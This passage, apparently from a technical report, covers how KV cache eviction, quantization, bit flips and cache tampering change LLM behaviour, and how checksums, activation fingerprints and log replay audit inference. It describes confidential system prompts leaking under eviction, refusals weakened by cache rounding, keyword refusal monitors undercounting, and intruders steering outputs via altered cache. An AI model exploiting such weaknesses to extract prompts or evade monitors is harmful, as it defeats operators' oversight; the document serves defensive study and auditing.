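Suppose a system prompt consists of a 100-token confidentiality instruction followed by a 100-token task instruction. At a compression ratio of 0.5, StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 96. The model can then attend to only 4 tokens of the confidentiality instruction and 96 of the task instruction, while the log contains both in full.

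Chen, Geh and colleagues tested this kind of prompt with 541 task instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. They compressed only the system prompt, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions, which it was supposed to refuse under the confidentiality instruction. They measured leakage by comparing the reply with the system prompt.

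When the confidentiality instruction came first, the models generally kept following the task instruction even at very high compression, but they soon began to reveal the system prompt. An operator who tested only the quality of ordinary answers would have noticed almost no change. At the highest ratios, leakage fell again because too little of the prompt remained for the model to repeat, so a low leakage rate doesn't prove that the model is still following the confidentiality instruction.

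When the order was reversed, the models stopped following the task instruction much sooner, though the results weren't the exact reverse of the original ones. The results also varied between policies and between the two models, so an operator can't predict from one combination of policy and model how another will behave.

The paper proposes a change called fair eviction. If two instructions contain $n_X$ and $n_Y$ tokens, the policy has to keep $b_X$ and $b_Y$ of them so that

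$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}.$$

In the example above, about half of each instruction would be kept. The original policy still determines which tokens to keep within each instruction. A simpler alternative is a whitelist, which exempts the most important words from deletion and deletes others to make room.

To compare fair eviction with the whitelist, Chen, Geh and colleagues averaged the gain in accuracy on the task instruction and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For StreamingLLM at ratios from 0.4 to 0.7, fair eviction gained 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen by this measure, and the whitelist did nearly as well. For the other four policies, fair eviction gained at most 0.05, while the whitelist gained 0.07 to 0.12 on Qwen. An operator who knows which rules matter should therefore exempt those rules' tokens from eviction, much as a harness can pin rules during compaction.

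Deleting equal shares of each instruction doesn't guarantee a good result. K-Norm already deleted similar shares of both instructions, but performance still fell a lot because it often deleted the wrong tokens. Both remedies also require identifying where each instruction starts and ends. This is easy for a system prompt compressed in advance, the only case the paper tested, but much harder when the server compresses a conversation while it is still going on.

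Later work found other kinds of failure. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) shortened the cache for prompts of about 1,920 tokens and found that every policy failed unless it protected certain positions at the start and end of the prompt. The best policy without this protection reached 12 percent of the full cache's score. This failure is at least easy to see, because the model repeated fragments unrelated to the question until it hit the output limit.

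Evicting cache entries can also make a keyword filter undercount refusals. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of filler, once with the full cache and once with 30 percent of it. A filter that searches for standard refusal phrases found refusals in 98 percent of replies with the full cache and 80.5 percent with the reduced one. A trained classifier put the rates at 99 and 99.5 percent. The filter and the classifier disagreed in 56 cases, and a human reader agreed with the classifier in 53. In most of the disputed cases, the model had refused in words that the filter didn't recognise.

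The effect varies with the setup. It disappeared with SnapKV and with no filler, but for Llama-3.2-3B with 4-bit weights the filter's count fell from 96 to 39 percent. On another set of harmful requests, the classifier also found fewer refusals, 92.5 percent instead of 97, so eviction may sometimes weaken the refusals themselves. *AnchorKV* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding a safety term to the score that decides which tokens reach the model's later layers. Operators should test their monitors with the eviction settings they use in production.

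### Rounding the entries that remain

*No Token Left Behind: Reliable KV Cache Compression* (2024) was an early proposal to store the less important entries at lower precision instead of deleting them. (The paper is unrelated to the LMSYS post with the same main title.) Many servers now store the whole cache at lower precision, a technique called quantization. The cache still has an entry for every token, but each number takes 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 16.

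A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software spreads 16 evenly spaced levels over the range of the numbers it stores. How much information is lost depends on which numbers share a scale. Suppose one channel (one position in the key vectors) ranges from 0 to 30 and another from 0 to 0.9. With a shared scale, the levels are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30, and every number in the second channel becomes 0. If the second channel has its own scale, its levels are only 0.06 apart and most of the information survives. The software can use one scale for a whole layer, for each token, or for each channel or group of channels. Using more scales, each covering fewer numbers, loses less information but takes more memory.

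Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how rounding cached entries affects refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the harmful requests that each model refused with a 16-bit cache and counted how many it complied with after rounding. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2 percent of them. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3 percent worse, so an operator who monitored perplexity would have seen no reason for concern.

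No bit width was safe for every model. Qwen-2.5-7B broke down at 6 bits and lost 90.3 percent of its refusals at 4 bits, though its perplexity rose so much that any monitoring would have caught the problem. Gemma-2-9B was fine at 3 bits but lost 91.8 percent of its refusals at 2 bits. These are older models, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

Settings that people use in practice can also cause the problem. With an 8-bit cache in vLLM, Qwen lost 30.3 percent of its refusals in the `fp8_e5m2` format and 7.1 percent in the more precise `fp8_e4m3` format. A log that records only "8-bit cache" would not show which format was used.

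The right repair also depends on the model. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its losses at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 percent and took 7 percent more memory than rounding every layer. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale barely helped Qwen, but it reduced Gemma's losses at 2 bits to 2.7 percent. Xu and colleagues' procedure for choosing a repair takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, which is short enough to repeat whenever an operator changes the model or the cache format.

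### What to record about deleted and rounded entries

For a server that shrinks its cache, the log should include:

- the eviction policy, its version and its settings, such as how many early tokens it protects
- the compression ratio or the cache budget
- the point in the conversation at which each deletion took place
- the positions that remained, for every layer and head
- the exact number format, which numbers share a scale, and any layers kept at full precision.

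Someone with these details, plus the weights and the tokens, could rebuild the state the model used by deleting and rounding the same entries at the same points. The timing matters because each new token's entry depends on the entries available when the model computed it.

The record of which positions were retained takes the most space. It needs one bit per token and head to show whether an entry was kept, or 288 bits (36 bytes) per token in Qwen3-8B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the record takes 3.6 MB, which is nine times the size of the token log but 4,096 times smaller than the cached state. For later deletions, we only have to list the entries removed, because a deleted entry is never restored.

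StreamingLLM's positions follow from its settings, so they don't need to be stored, and a policy that deletes entries at random needs only its random seed stored. A replay could in principle reproduce the choices of an attention-based policy, but rounding may change a close decision, so storing the positions is safer.

Software can use this record to calculate each instruction's keep rate, the share of its entries that survived. A rule with a keep rate of 5 percent in a prompt that kept 50 percent overall should trigger an alert, and the transcript shown to a monitor should mark such a rule as mostly deleted. If a system prompt is compressed in advance, the operator can check the keep rates once, before any user sends a request.

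K-Norm's poor results show that a healthy keep rate isn't enough, so the operator also has to test the model's behavior. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), which proposes its own eviction method, warns that users can't always see the resulting errors and advises testing accuracy at the ratio the operator will use in deployment.

### What one flipped bit does

Unplanned changes leave no such record. A memory fault can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and an attacker can cause this deliberately by accessing neighbouring memory rapidly and repeatedly, a technique called Rowhammer. Weights and caches are both at risk, but a prefix cache is particularly vulnerable because the server keeps a single copy of a shared system prompt's state, and every request with that prompt reads it.

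Yamamoto and Matsuura tested the effect of single bit flips by injecting them in software while running Qwen3-8B in vLLM. The system prompt was about 103 tokens long and filled six shared cache blocks. Each cached number was stored in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions, 2,400 in all, and in each trial flipped that bit in one randomly chosen cached number.

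At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the output nearly always stayed coherent, even when it changed. Of the 176 trials in which the text became nonsensical or repetitive, 175 involved the top three exponent bits. This makes sense because a flip in the top exponent bit can multiply or divide a number by $2^{128}$, while a flip in the fraction changes it by less than half. Between 20 and 92 percent of the requests that shared the prompt got a different response, depending on the bit position.

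In 120 trials with two groups of requests, the group with a different system prompt didn't read the damaged block and got exactly the same responses as before. An operator watching average quality across a service could therefore miss a fault that affects one customer's application.

The damage also persisted. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 requests in a row after each of 240 flips, on Qwen3-8B and a second model of the same size. The share of changed responses showed no significant trend over these 24,000 requests, and the damaged block stayed in the cache throughout.

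For a flip in the largest fraction bit on Qwen3-8B, that share was 52.3 percent. Suppose that such a flip happens just before 100 requests arrive one at a time:

- Without a check, about 52 responses change.
- If the server checks the block before each use, the first request exposes the fault. The server recomputes the block, and the flip changes no responses.
- If the flip happens just after the first check, the first response has a 52 percent chance of changing, and the second request exposes the fault.

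With a check, a server that processes 32 requests together could change about 17 responses in the worst of these cases, however many requests follow. Without one, about 5,230 of 10,000 responses would change.

### Why the answers don't reveal the fault

A changed response can still be correct, so these figures are a poor measure of harm. In a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (November 2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura counted how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives their results for the largest fraction bit, per 10,000 answers that were correct without the flip.

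| Task | Changed | Became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (MBPP+) | 1,300 | 29 | 0.023 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 53 | 31 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 6,400 | 380 | 0.060 |

A flip made about as many programming answers wrong as trivia answers, although trivia looks by far the most vulnerable in the last column. Trivia answers rarely changed, but when they did, they were usually wrong, probably because a short answer leaves little room for harmless rewording. Strict scoring also contributed, since it counted "Tamar River" as wrong where the expected answer was "Tamar". By the paper's own reading of the answers, the share of changed answers that were wrong was 0.47.

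Nobody scored the 52 changed responses in the earlier example, which came from ordinary chat requests. About one of them would be harmful if the harmful share were as low as in programming, and about 31 if it were as high as in trivia.

Monitoring the answers is a poor way to detect such faults because they cause harm almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway, so the errors look ordinary. Yamamoto and Matsuura identified these questions by sampling 16 answers per question with no fault present. These questions made up 11 percent of the trivia items but accounted for all 204 cases of harm.

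Harmless changes in the answers aren't a useful signal either, because processing a request alongside different requests changed 11 percent of the programming answers, while a flip changed 13 percent. In the multiple-choice test, format checks would have caught 303 of the 659 harmful cases, those where the model never closed its answer tag. They would have caught none in programming or trivia.

A fourth task used 100 borderline requests to test whether the model followed a system prompt telling it to decline requests for medical advice. In 11 of 30 flips, the model refused as required but then made a medical claim, such as blaming a stiff neck on the user's pillow. These cases came from only two of the requests, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, a filter that stopped checking at the refusal would have passed these replies, and anyone reading the transcript would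 have blamed the model.

### How a checksum catches a changed block

A checksum tests the stored numbers directly. In the version that Yamamoto and Matsuura built for vLLM, the server computes a SHA-256 digest of a block across all layers once the block is full. vLLM registers a block in its index slightly before the model finishes writing it, so the server has to wait for the writing to finish before it computes the digest. Whenever a later request finds the block in the cache, the server computes the digest again and compares the two. If they differ, it discards the block and runs prefill again for those tokens.

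The check detected all 120 flips in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without faults. The model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference due to noise.

However, this speed test ran only one request at a time, on a workstation where the processor and the GPU share memory. On most servers they have separate memory, so each check would have to copy the block from one to the other. A block of 16 tokens takes 2.25 MiB in Qwen3-8B. A system prompt of 1,600 tokens would mean copying and hashing 225 MiB for every request that reuses it, and a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens would mean 14.7 GB. Operators should measure the slowdown on their own hardware before relying on the reported figure. A faster hash would help, and it would be adequate for detecting accidental bit flips, since they aren't crafted to match a digest. Computing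 the digest on the GPU would avoid the copying.

The server compares digests when it schedules a request, but the GPU reads the block a moment later, so a flip in between still reaches that batch. A flip in a new block can also reach a batch if another request uses the block before the server has taken its first digest. For agents, the gap between check and use may be much longer, because the server checks a block only when a request looks it up. If a flip happens early in a long response, the model may keep reading the damaged block until the response ends.

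The log should record every failed comparison, with the time, the block's hash and the GPU. It should also list the responses that used the block since its last successful check, because someone may need to rerun them.

### Error-correcting memory and the patch that vLLM declined

Many GPUs have error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs a single flipped bit in a group and detects two, but can miss three or more. It uses some memory and reduces speed, and some cloud providers leave it off by default. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, told its members that turning ECC on had stopped two earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. However, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports causing double and triple flips on GPUs with ECC enabled, so it isn't a complete defence. Still, Yamamoto and Matsuura cite results from one GPU model where, with ECC, there was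 only one silent error for every 94 detectable ones. An operator who sees a burst of reported memory errors should therefore clear that GPU's cache and mark the affected period in the log.

Yamamoto and Matsuura sent their checksum to vLLM's maintainers as a patch in April 2026. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. They have a good case, since an attacker would need to share a GPU with the victim without hardware partitioning, and nobody has yet used Rowhammer to flip a bit in a long-lived prefix block. Researchers also haven't shown Rowhammer flips on GPUs with HBM, the type of memory in most large AI servers.

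The paper favors applying the patch before anyone demonstrates a complete attack, because one flip can affect all of an application's users for a long time without any visible sign. In one large provider's records, 99 percent of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but some system prompts stayed in use for up to 1,200 minutes. The paper also raises its severity rating from 1.8 to 5.3 out of 10, mostly because of flips that make the output collapse, which an operator would notice quickly. Silent flips alone would score 2.5.

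The maintainers' decision seems reasonable for a default setting, but bits can also flip by accident, without an attacker, and neither paper measures how often this happens in working servers. Turning on ECC is a sensible minimum for anyone who may have to explain a serious incident from their logs. The checksum is worth adding if its overhead turns out to be low on their hardware, but they would have to maintain its roughly 100 lines of code themselves.

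### Intruders, and entries that were wrong from the start

Two studies from 2025 assumed an intruder who could write to the cache directly, which is much more access than Rowhammer gives. Neither intruder could change the prompt or the weights, so the input would look normal in a transcript.

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) assumed that an intruder could read and replace cached state in storage or as it moved between hardware components. In 64 of 324 configurations on four Qwen3 models, the response switched to the intruder's chosen topic. This happened only when the replacement covered every layer. In one case, the model stayed on the original topic for about 800 tokens after the replacement, so anyone looking for the cause near the switch would have looked in the wrong place. All the tests used the same question, about espresso, so the 20 percent success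 rate may not hold for other questions.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, an intruder could alter cached keys while the model was running. This cut the score on a reading comprehension test from 77.4 to 7.2 and reduced accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive or negative by more than 23 percent. Mild changes had no effect on agents' success rate. The study also tested simple defences, such as clearing part of the cache at intervals, but the test gives little evidence of whether they work because there was no damage for them to prevent. Accuracy under attack was 60 percent with every defence and with none.

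A checksum would catch either kind of tampering if the server computed the digest before the tampering and checked it again before using the entry. For state that moves between machines, the receiving machine has to do the check. But SHA-256 uses no secret key, so an intruder who can write to both the cache and the stored digests can change an entry and replace its digest with a matching one. To prevent this, the server can either store the digests where the intruder can't write or use a keyed digest, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep that key out of the intruder's reach. Neither measure helps against someone who controls the serving program, since that program computes the digests.

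A checksum also can't show that an entry was correct to begin with. If $S_{\text{stored}}$ is the state at the moment the server took the digest, the log matches the model's state when

$$S_{\text{used}} = S_{\text{stored}} \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{stored}} = S(x_{\text{sent}}) \text{ up to rounding}.$$

The checksum tests only whether a cached block has changed since the server took the digest. If the server computed the block with the wrong adapter, or a bit flipped before the server took the digest, the checksum will match every time and the model will keep using the wrong state. Detecting these errors requires running the logged tokens through the model again and comparing the result with the cached block.

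## Replaying the log to test whether it explains the output

A replay runs the logged tokens through the model again, starting from an empty cache, and checks how well the result explains the recorded output. It can expose cache errors that a checksum misses. It can also show that the model received different tokens from those in the log, since a response to other tokens may be an unlikely continuation of the logged ones.

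The procedure is short:

1. Collect the logged tokens of the prompt and the response, the settings, and the sampling seed (the number from which the server derives its random choices).
2. Load the weights and adapter that the log names on a trusted server with an empty cache.
3. Run prefill once over the prompt and the response together.
4. At each position in the response, compare the recorded token with what the model predicts from the tokens before it.

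Replaying a log is faster than generating the response again because the model only has to prefill the logged text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. If each prompt in an agent session extends the previous one exactly, a single pass over the final context covers every response. In the earlier example of 50 calls whose context grows evenly to 100,000 tokens, that pass would process 100,000 tokens, compared with about 2.55 million for 50 separate replays.

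If the server deliberately evicts or rounds cache entries, the replay must do the same. Otherwise, it will flag responses that the server produced as the operator intended.

### Why comparing the text fails

On most servers, generating the response again with the same seed and comparing the two texts is not a reliable test, because they differ even when nothing is wrong. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

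Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why the order changes between runs. A server processes requests in batches, and its kernels (the GPU programs that do the arithmetic) split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

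After such a split, each run continues from its own text, so one rounding error can make the two outputs very different. A replay avoids this by predicting each token from the recorded tokens before it, so a harmless split at token 103 affects the comparison only at that token.

Caching also changes the order of additions. Suppose an attention kernel sums its terms in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs four blocks for 128 tokens. But if 80 of them are already cached and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the rest.

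*The Illusion of Equivalence* measured this effect in three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which solved school maths problems with and without the cache. At 16-bit precision (FP16), the two runs produced different text in all 31,500 pairs, even when the models always took the most probable token. At 32-bit precision (FP32), no tokens differed in 600 problems per model, which is good evidence that rounding causes the difference.

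The 100 percent figure is less convincing. *The Illusion of Equivalence* also reports a smaller test in which FP16 changed only about 1 percent of tokens. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the 128-token runs should have agreed from start to finish. The average distance between the cached and uncached predictions was also about 100 times as large in the main test as in the smaller one, and the paper doesn't explain why. Operators should measure how often cached and uncached runs differ on their own systems.

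### Servers that repeat their results exactly

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Answering 1,000 requests with Qwen3-8B took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

Other developers have since reduced this slowdown. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, describes how SGLang adopted the kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34 percent, compared with 62 percent for the original version. Gond, Kamath and colleagues found in *LLM-42* (2026) that on a shared server, a single request for exact results still forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) controls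 the shape of each batch instead of replacing the kernels, and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. By November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues had reduced the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times that of an ordinary server in *Detent* (2026), compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang.

Batch invariance alone doesn't guarantee an exact replay, because the server generates a response token by token and the replay processes it in one pass. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference by generating a response, running prefill over the same tokens on a second copy of the server, and comparing the model's raw next-token scores at 384 positions. The table shows the number of positions at which every bit agreed. FA3 and Triton are two versions of the attention kernel.

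| Server and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Vosti, a serving program that Qin and colleagues built and formally verified for this purpose, is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. On the other servers, exact replay depends on the combination of model and kernel, so an operator has to test the combination in use. Most operators will therefore need a replay that tolerates some rounding differences but little else. Qin and colleagues also point out that a server that repeats its results exactly can still repeat a wrong result.

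### Comparing fingerprints of the model's activations

One way to do this is to store a little of the model's internal activity during generation and compare it with the replay. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server takes the model's last-layer activations, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, once for the prompt and then at every 32nd new token. It keeps only the 128 largest numbers and their positions, because rounding distorts large numbers least. A small number is often the difference between two large ones and may consist mostly of rounding error.

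To save space, the server computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients instead of the positions. For a smaller example, suppose the two largest numbers are 7 at position 10 and 11 at position 12. The line $y = 2x - 13$ passes through both, so the server stores 2 and −13. If the replay also finds its largest numbers at positions 10 and 12, the line gives 7 and 11 for comparison. If it finds them at positions 10 and 20, the line gives 27 at position 20, which almost certainly differs from the number there. A change in position therefore produces a wrong value. The real method uses whole-number arithmetic, so the polynomial adds no rounding errors.

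Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per new token. This is twice the size of the token log but about 18,000 times smaller than Qwen3-8B's cached state.

The check compares the numbers in two parts. In BF16, the exponent gives a number's rough size and the fraction gives its finer detail. A replay fails if any of these limits is exceeded:

- 38 of the 128 exponents disagree
- where the exponents agree, the fractions differ by 10 steps on average
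- where the exponents agree, the median difference between the fractions is 8 steps.

When Ong and colleagues replayed honest responses on different GPUs and with different attention kernels, at most 28 exponents disagreed, and the other two measures never exceeded 6.3 and 4, respectively. They then generated responses with a system prompt that they left out of the replay. The three prompts they tried were an instruction to advertise a vitamin mix, an instruction to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, and the single sentence "Always praise tacos". At least 95, 74 and 67 exponents disagreed, respectively, so every altered response failed the check.

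The method had no false alarms and missed nothing in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the errors in their honest runs, so the false-alarm rate on other hardware could be higher. The gap between 28 and 67 leaves a good margin for detecting added instructions of this kind, but Ong and colleagues expect minor changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. A lost rule of ten tokens in a context of 100,000 is probably closer to a minor change than to a new system prompt.

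### Scoring the recorded tokens

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, needs no fingerprints. It relies on the way in which vLLM and many other serving programs draw a token at random. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$. The server adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$ (a setting that controls how varied the output is), and picks the token with the highest total:

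$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i .$$

The seed determines the noise, so a replay with the same seed adds exactly the same noise. Only rounding, or a real fault, can then make it pick a different token. If the log contains token $t^*$ and the replay picks $\hat t$, the score for that position is

$$\min\left(z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*},\ \Delta_{\max}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is a cap that stops a few extreme values from dominating the average. The score is 0 if the two tokens are the same.

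Suppose that the replay of the river question gives these totals at a temperature of 1:

| Next token | Raw score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Rhine | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Volga | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The replay picks "Danube". If the log contains "Rhine", the score is 0.1, and a small rounding error could have changed the choice. If it contains "Volga", the score is 3.5, which rounding would very rarely produce.

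One token's score is usually weak evidence, so the operator averages the scores over a batch of tokens. The operator then replays responses from servers known to be working and sets the threshold at the average that only 1 percent of these honest batches exceed. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their methods at false-positive rates up to 1 percent. The table gives the smallest batch they tested that almost perfectly separated faulty from honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. Activation-DiFR, their version with stored fingerprints, shrinks the activations with a random projection and measures the distance between the original and the replay.

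| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Cache rounded to 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected |

Activation-DiFR can't detect the wrong seed or temperature because neither affects the activations for a given text. Token-DiFR detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens when the replay used the same type of GPU and the same software as the original, so matching the hardware is worth some effort.

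The third row concerns a state mismatch. Ten thousand tokens is about 20 responses of 500 tokens, so Token-DiFR can show that a server has been using an 8-bit cache that isn't recorded in the log, but not that the cache affected a particular response.

The size of the disagreements between tokens is more informative than their number, so just counting the tokens that agree would be a poor test. In honest runs on vLLM, 97 to nearly 100 percent of tokens agreed, compared with 96 or 97 percent for an 8-bit cache and 92 or 93 percent for 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent agreed, because one token is often much more likely than the others.

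If nobody recorded the seed, the operator can still check how probable the recorded tokens are, on average, under the model. Detecting faults such as rounded weights this way takes about 5 to 10 times as much text as it does with the seed. The test is also easy to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights until its average matched that of an unaltered model, the test did little better than chance.

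### Looking for one bad decision

An average over all the tokens works well for faults that affect every token a little, but it can miss a lost rule, which may affect only one. In the museum example, the log contains the rule about showing each page before publishing it, but the summary left that rule out. Replaying the full log might show a strong preference for asking the user at the point where the agent published a page. Most of the other tokens in the response would be the same either way, so the average would hardly change.

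It therefore makes sense to check a single response's highest score as well as its average. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 scored above 1.9 and one in 100,000 above 4.3. An alert set at 4.3 would falsely flag about 1 percent of honest 1,000-token responses. That estimate is rough because only about four tokens in their data scored so high, and an operator would need a much larger sample for a reliable one.

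Servers often exclude improbable tokens before drawing one. A recorded token that the replay excludes gets the maximum score, but this deserves less attention than other high scores because rounding can push a token across the cutoff. This happened to 4 in 10,000 honest tokens, so a response of 1,000 tokens would have a 33 percent chance of containing at least one such token.

Karvonen and colleagues used a similar approach to detect a different fault, a simulated bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1 percent of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average score couldn't distinguish this bug from benign variation. After they set all but the highest scores to zero, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect it perfectly. They didn't test whether high scores reveal a missing rule.

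### Which mismatches the studies tested

Both studies were mainly about providers that run a cheaper model than the one they advertise, so they cover only some of the faults that matter to someone keeping logs.

| Mismatch | TOPLOC | DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| The model received a system prompt that the log lacks | Three prompts tested, all detected | Probably seen in two public services |
| The log contains text that the model didn't receive | Inferred | Inferred |
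| Different or rounded weights | Different models tested, all detected | 4-bit weights tested and detected |
| Cache rounded to 8 bits | Inferred | Tested and detected, given enough tokens |
| Evicted entries, another adapter's state or flipped bits | Inferred | Inferred |

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies offering Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes sampling noise and the need for a seed. Three services diverged more than the others from the reference model. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, but they didn't separate its effect from other causes.

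The second row includes removed reasoning and compaction, the most common input mismatches. A replay should detect them, as it detects an added system prompt, because the model's state depends on everything in its context. How often it would detect them is unknown, but an operator can measure this by removing known passages from some test prompts, generating responses, and replaying those responses with the passages restored.

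### How many responses to audit

Auditors don't need to replay the whole log. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an audit system for catching a hacked server that hides stolen model weights in its responses, and the system can also find ordinary faults. A separate, isolated server replays a random sample of the logged responses, and people investigate any large discrepancies. Two of the paper's conditions matter for any audit: people who might tamper with the server should not be able to predict which responses the auditors will choose, and nobody should be able to change the log afterwards without leaving a trace.

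If the auditors replay each response with probability $p$, and $n$ responses have a fault that a replay always detects, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

Auditing 1 percent of responses catches at least one of 300 bad ones with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. The probability is the same whether the 300 are among ten thousand responses or a million, although auditing 1 percent of a million means checking 100 times as many responses.

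If the replay misses a share $m$ of the bad responses it examines, the formula becomes

$$1 - \left(1 - p(1-m)\right)^n .$$

With 1 percent audits, this gives:

| Share missed | Chance of catching one of 300 | Bad responses needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 90% | 26% | 2,995 |

The second formula assumes that each bad response has an independent chance of going unnoticed. If a replay can't detect a type of fault, $m$ is 1 for that fault and auditing more responses won't help. The best way to estimate $m$ is to plant known faults of each type in test traffic and count how many the replay misses.

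Random audits are also likely to miss a rare event, because a single bad response has only a 1 percent chance of being selected. When an agent has deleted something important, the operator should replay that session directly. It would also be sensible to replay every action that triggers another alarm.

False alarms limit how far an operator can trust one failed replay. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses a day, 300 of them bad. A 1 percent audit covers about 1,000 responses, including about 3 bad ones. If the replay wrongly flags 1 percent of good responses, it produces about 10 false alarms. Most flagged responses would be fine, so someone has to work out the cause of each failure before drawing conclusions.

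### Finding the cause of a failed replay

A failed replay shows only that the logged tokens, the trusted weights and the recorded output are inconsistent with each other. To narrow down the cause, an engineer can first replay a few other responses from the same server. If they all fail, the trusted server probably has a setting, such as YaRN, that differs from the original server's. The engineer can then change one thing at a time and score the recorded output again.

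1. Turn caching off on the original server. The engineer first scores the output with caching on, then with it off. If the output fits only with caching on, the model read a cached state that the logged tokens wouldn't produce, and the engineer should save the entry before it disappears. If the output fits both ways, the cache isn't to blame, and something else about the original server differs from the trusted one. If it fits neither way, the bad entry may already be gone. Cached blocks often last only minutes, which is why this test comes first.

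2. Run the request in a batch by itself. With caching still off, the engineer compares the score with those from several larger batches. If the score crosses the threshold in some batches and not in others, rounding is the likely cause and the threshold is too strict. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, vary more because the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. If the score stays high in every batch, rounding is an unlikely explanation. Gond and colleagues warn that turning off batching severely reduces throughput, so this test belongs on a spare server.

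3. Try older weights and other adapters. If an earlier version fits, either the server was still running it or the log names the wrong version. If the earlier version fits better than the current one but still not well, the model may have read old cached state with new weights, as happened after the update that Song and colleagues tested. The engineer can check by computing the prompt's state with the old weights and scoring the response with the new ones.

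If none of these changes helps, the logged tokens are probably not the ones the model received. The engineer can then try likely alternatives, such as the same conversation without its earlier reasoning, or with a summary in place of the history. An alternative that makes the recorded output much more likely is a strong lead but not proof, because many contexts can make the same output likely.

### What a successful replay leaves open

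A replay can reveal a mismatch only if the mismatch made the recorded output less likely. If a user asks which river is longer, "the Danube" is a likely answer whether or not the context mentions a daughter's homework. Karvonen and colleagues consider a response legitimate if a misconfigured model happens to produce exactly the same tokens as the correct one. That standard is reasonable for checking the quality of a service, but the log is still wrong, and the next response may depend on the difference. Stored fingerprints are more sensitive because they can reveal a changed state even when the text is the same.

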